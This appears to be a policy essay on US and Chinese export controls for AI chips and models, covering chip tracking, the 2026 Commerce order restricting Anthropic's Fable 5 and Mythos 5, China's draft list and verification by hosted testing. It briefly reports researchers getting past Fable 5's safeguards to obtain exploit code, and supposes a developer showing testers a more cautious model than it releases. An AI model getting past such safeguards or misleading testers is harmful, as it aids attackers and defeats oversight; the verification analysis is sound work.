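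The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond when reporters asked about it. In December 2025, Nvidia announced optional software to let customers monitor their chips, including their location, so the basic method looks feasible. It is much less certain that the method would survive a determined attempt to steal the keys.

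The bill was not law as of early December 2026. It is one of the three that Senator Scott cleared for the annual defence bill, whose final text was due that month.

### Tracking, renting and limits on training

Location checks would catch some smuggling, but they show only where a chip is, whereas the Serpukhov engineers could also see something of what the computers were doing. Renting chips over a network restores some of that visibility, because the provider knows who the customer is, how many chips they use and for how long.

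| Arrangement | Where the hardware is | What the customer does with it | How quickly access can end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale with resident engineers | Known | Partly visible from logs and visits | Slowly, by withholding spare parts |
| Sale with location checks | Known roughly, while the chip replies | Not visible | Not at all, unless the chip has a remote lock |
| Rented computing power | Known | Partly visible to the provider | At once |

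Export controls are easier to enforce on computers that are rented out than on computers that are sold. But a provider can't always tell AI training from other heavy use, especially if the customer encrypts its work, and a customer can hide behind a front company. The provider could learn more by inspecting the customer's code, but few developers would rent on those terms.

An agreement to limit AI training would need more than any of these arrangements provides. Suppose the United States and China agreed that nobody would train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. An H200 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and a training run might use 40 per cent of that. Breaking the limit would take 10,000 chips about 290 days, or 50,000 chips about two months. So inspectors would have to account for nearly all of each country's chips. Estimates of how many chips smugglers have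 taken to China could easily be off by enough chips for a forbidden training run.

The Chip Security Act would reduce the uncertainty for American chips exported from about 2028 onwards, if it passes soon and Commerce takes the full year. It wouldn't help with older chips or with Huawei's. Export controls give Washington a reason to build tracking tools, but they also push China towards chips that those tools don't cover.

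Researchers have looked for methods that don't depend on who made the chip. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker, Lennart Heim and colleagues describe six largely independent approaches. One uses security features built into chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Using several together would help, because a cheat would have to defeat them all. But many of the devices don't exist yet, and nobody has tested them against a government trying to cheat.

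### Whether a buyer would trust the hardware

A buyer may fear that a chip able to report its location can also report other things or shut down on command. China raised this objection in July 2025, when its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20 chip, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. Washington had decided about two weeks earlier to let Nvidia resume selling the chip. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors or remote switches. Beijing also had commercial reasons to steer buyers towards Chinese chips, but the fear is reasonable because it is extremely difficult to prove that a complex chip contains no hidden function.

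For this reason, separate monitoring devices are more promising than features inside the chip. Engineers from both countries could design a simple device together, publish the design and take apart random samples. In the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, each side similarly relied on instruments it had brought. A jointly designed device might still contain a flaw that one side planted and the other missed, the danger that Bucknall and colleagues identify in verification research.

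China would also expect to check American data centres, where most of the world's largest training runs take place. The Chip Security Act covers only exported chips and sends information about them only to Washington. It could produce useful engineering for a verification system, but an agreement would need the same checks on both countries' chips, and American companies would have to let in Chinese inspectors or their devices.

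Without such an agreement, Beijing would accept American monitoring only if it wanted American chips enough. Moscow accepted monitoring in 1971, when the best Soviet computer was far slower than the machines on offer. China has Huawei's chips and has been turning down even the H200. It might accept location checks for something better, such as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, but Faisal reports that the AI Overwatch Act would ban their sale to China for at least eighteen months. Congress may therefore pass a law that requires tracking on exported chips but bans selling China the chips it might accept tracking to get.

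## Controls on model weights and on access to models

Location checks work because a chip can be in only one place, but model weights are a file that can be copied anywhere. A model the size of DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, or learned numbers, which take up 1.6 terabytes at one byte each. The file would fit on a portable drive, or could be sent across a border in about three and a half hours over a connection of one gigabit per second.

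A thief needs only one copy of a model, compared with thousands of chips. The owner still has the original and may not notice the theft, and no government can recall the copies. Running a model requires chips, so chip controls limit how many people a country can serve with a copied model. But about a dozen H200s could hold a model of that size in memory, and smugglers can easily supply that many.

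An export licence also restrains only an owner who intends to obey the law. For closed models, good computer security probably matters more than licensing.

### The weights rule of January 2025

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, in its last week in office. Most of the rule concerned chips, but it also created the first American export control on model weights, which required a licence for closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The rule exempted open-weight models of any size. This avoided a dispute over the right to publish, but it meant that a rival or a terrorist could still get a powerful model the easiest way, by downloading it.

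The threshold measured the computing used to train a model, not what the model could do. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, matching a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in January 2025 would take about a ninth as many two years later. Officials would have had to keep lowering the threshold to cover the same abilities.

The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025 without ever enforcing it, but the Bureau of Industry and Security formally removed it only in November 2026, in the same document that restricted rented computing power. The weights category was therefore still in the regulations when the government decided to restrict two models in June 2026, but officials used other powers.

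### The order on Fable and Mythos

Anthropic restricted its own model before any government did. From April 2026 it shared Claude Mythos only with selected defenders, through Project Glasswing. By July the programme included 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. Dario Amodei also refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for help with cyberattacks. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went only to Glasswing partners. Three days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, use either model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company shut off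 both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

The order followed a report from Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says many weaker models could find the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same code, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Anthropic had an obvious interest in finding this, but if it is right, the order denied foreigners capabilities they could get from a Chinese company.

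On 26 June the department exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The department lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocked more harmless requests. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Fortune (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests.

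The status of Mythos 5 is less clear. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* says the order ended for both models on 30 June. Two weeks later, MacCarthy and Schonander wrote that the government still restricted Mythos 5 to approved American users. Both accounts could be right, because Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on access for its foreign partners. After losing its newest products for more than two weeks, Anthropic may well have sought approval that no rule required.

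### Whether answering a prompt is an export

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for a particular export. Officials had often used such letters to restrict chip sales to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented, because it applied to every foreign national in the world.

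The letter cited two powers. One lets the department require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The other, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Neither clearly covers people who only use a model. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, but someone who sends Fable a prompt never sees its weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. Mayer Brown cites three earlier opinions, still on the bureau's website, in which the bureau said that using software over a network is not an export.

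The government's best argument is probably that if a rival can train a copy of a model on its answers, a technique called distillation, then supplying enough answers gives away part of the technology. A counterargument in the Harvard Law Review is that engineers can also work backwards, with difficulty, from a finished program to its source code, yet the rules don't treat showing a foreigner the finished program as an export. That seems right for an ordinary user, but less convincing for a company that sends a huge number of prompts to copy the model.

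An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the order a week later, possibly before any court could decide the question. As of December 2026, the American position is unsettled. The weights category and the June order are both gone, but developers know the department could send another letter.

### China's draft list

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to their export control catalogue. Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) counts 23 of them in AI, covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The draft would ban exports of 14 technologies and restrict exports of the other 26, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

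The ban would cover the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, agents built for defence or critical infrastructure, and AI that writes and alters malicious code. The restrictions would cover powerful models. According to Rong (2026), in the Chinese magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a model would qualify if it was trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, had at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranked among the world's ten most capable. The training figure is the same as in the abandoned American rule.

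The exemptions are broad. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that foreigners could keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, even if the models were on the list, and that technology already made public through open-source releases or academic papers would stay outside the controls. Rong notes that Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed 2 trillion parameters, but their open versions would be exempt. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is also that large, but it would not be exempt because it is closed.

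Beijing thus proposed to control the transfer of models while leaving access to them free. Washington's June order had restricted access as well.

The exemption for open models covers technology that is already public, so a developer might still need permission to release a new model. The Commerce Ministry promised simpler licensing for open-source exports, which would be unnecessary if every open release were exempt. DeepSeek and MiniMax also went through a registration process for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). If new releases do need permission, Beijing could choose to stop a Chinese company from publishing a model like Mythos, the release that Mallaby fears most.

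The draft also has commercial aims. Rong traces it partly to Manus, a Chinese-founded agent company that moved to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. Beijing blocked the sale in April 2026. *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry also gave safety reasons, including "ensuring that AI remains under human control".

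The ministries took public comments until 15 November. It isn't clear whether they have adopted a final list, but exporters have had to register certain technology transfers since the day the draft appeared.

### The encryption controls of the 1990s

The United States had tried before to control software that anyone could copy. For most of the 1990s, American companies needed a licence to export strong encryption, which officials classed with weapons because it could stop American intelligence from reading foreign messages. Ordinary software for foreign customers usually had to use keys of no more than 40 bits, while Americans could buy versions with 128-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. In January 1997 a graduate student at Berkeley broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours, using about 250 workstations.

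In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email that was stronger than the export controls allowed, and copies soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years, then closed the case without charges. MIT Press printed the program's source code as a book, because the controls covered software on disks but not on paper. European volunteers later scanned the printed code of a newer version and turned it back into a working program.

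The Clinton administration gave up most of its controls on encryption exports in January 2000. Companies could then sell retail products with keys of any length to almost any country after a single government review. Foreign firms were already selling strong encryption, so the controls cost American companies sales without keeping it from many people. Banks and online shops also needed strong encryption. In 1998 a machine costing less than $250,000 broke a 56-bit key in under three days, which made modest increases in the key-length limit look pointless. The government was also losing in court. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that encryption source code was protected speech, although the court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case. Foreign competition was probably the most important pressure, because it would have undermined the controls even if the government had won every lawsuit.

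The comparison with encryption fits open-weight models closely, since nobody can take back a file that thousands of people have downloaded. It fits closed models less well, because a few programmers could write good encryption software from published mathematics, whereas a leading AI model needs an expensive training run and its developer can keep the weights secret. A control on those weights might therefore hold until somebody releases an equally capable open model. Chinese developers publish most of their models, so if they are about eight months behind, as McGuire estimated, the control would protect an American model's abilities for about that long. The free-speech argument may also be weaker for weights, because nobody can read trillions of numbers the way programmers read and discuss source code.

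In 2015, researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak export-grade encryption keys, although the rules requiring them had ended, and that attackers could trick modern browsers into using them. The control was aimed at foreigners but had left Americans exposed as well. Keeping defensive AI from Chinese organisations could also expose Americans, because the United States and China use much of the same software and an attacker can use hacked computers in one country to reach computers in the other.

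### Testing a rival's model without its weights

Encryption software was useful only to people who had a copy, but outsiders can test a closed AI model by sending it prompts. This is called hosted testing, and American and Chinese experts could use it on closed models from each other's countries.

In a domestic example, Anthropic has promised US officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, engineers to help with the tests, and computing power to run them. A rival would get much less, perhaps a fixed number of prompts on one subject, such as pathogens. The cap would also reduce the risk of distillation, because copying a model takes far more answers than the few thousand a safety test might need.

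The testers would have to trust the host to run the right model. A developer could let them question a more cautious version than the one it planned to release. To make this harder, the developer could publish a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, before the test. Inspectors could later check that the released model had the same fingerprint. But this wouldn't prove that the fingerprinted file had produced the answers. Proving that would require trusted hardware or an inspector in the data centre, which would raise the same problems as verifying chips. The testers' questions would also show the host which attacks they knew about.

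Hosted testing is also the method most vulnerable to another order like the one in June. While that order was in force, even a British safety tester would have needed a licence to send Fable a prompt. For two weeks it also kept Anthropic's foreign staff from using Mythos 5, presumably including some who worked on safeguards. But the 26 June exemption shows that the Commerce Department can quickly make exceptions for selected users. A similar letter could allow a named Chinese team to run tests on a specified subject, up to a maximum number of prompts.

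The politics would be much harder than the drafting, and they led MacCarthy and Schonander to keep model access off the agenda. In November 2026 American AI companies were also clamping down on methods that Chinese developers had long relied on to build their models, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future*. A Chinese testing team would be asking for access just as those companies were trying to restrict it.

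The two countries could instead each test their own models and share their methods and some of their findings, without giving each other access to the models. This is closer to what MacCarthy and Schonander recommend. It would help each country learn what to test for, but it would be a poor way to confirm that a rival's model is safe, because a developer could report only the tests its model passed.

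Exchanging results works better for cyber defence. If an American company uses Mythos to find a flaw in a widely used program, it can report the flaw to the maintainers, who can release a fix that also protects Chinese users. That wouldn't help much with software used only in China, which Glasswing's members have little reason to examine.

A flaw can also be used in attacks until users install the repair. Since 2021 Chinese rules have required companies to report newly discovered flaws in their products to the government within two days, so American defenders would be wary of giving early warning. Chinese defenders have similar reason to worry about American intelligence agencies. China's draft list would add another obstacle by restricting exports of AI-assisted techniques for finding flaws, which shared cyber defence would need.

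Open-weight models avoid most of these problems. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues describe in *Beyond DeepSeek* how such models became central to Chinese AI after the chip controls of October 2022 and the launch of ChatGPT the following month. An American laboratory and a Chinese one can download the same model, check that their copies match, run the same test and compare the results. If the results differ, they know the cause is in their testing. They can also study the model's internal workings and look for safeguards that are harder to remove, a problem MacCarthy and Schonander consider suitable for joint work.

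| Method | What the rival gets | What the owner risks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted testing | Answers from a closed model | Some distillation, exposure of weak safeguards | The host could run a different model |
| Exchange of results | Test methods and findings | Clues to what its models can do | The rival can't check the findings |
| Open-weight models | The whole model | Little beyond what it has already published | Leaves out the strongest closed models |

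Relying on open models is lopsided because American experts can examine the inner workings of most leading Chinese models, but Chinese experts can't do the same with the best American ones. Beijing may not accept that for long, and if its final export list makes open releases harder, both countries will have fewer recent models to test together.

Even so, open models are the best place to start, since neither side has to ask for access. The laboratories could use them to develop a shared test for dangerous biological knowledge, for example, then each run the test on its own closed models and exchange results. Hosted testing would be worth the political trouble if one government needed to check a promise about a particular closed model, such as that its safeguards block help with making pathogens.
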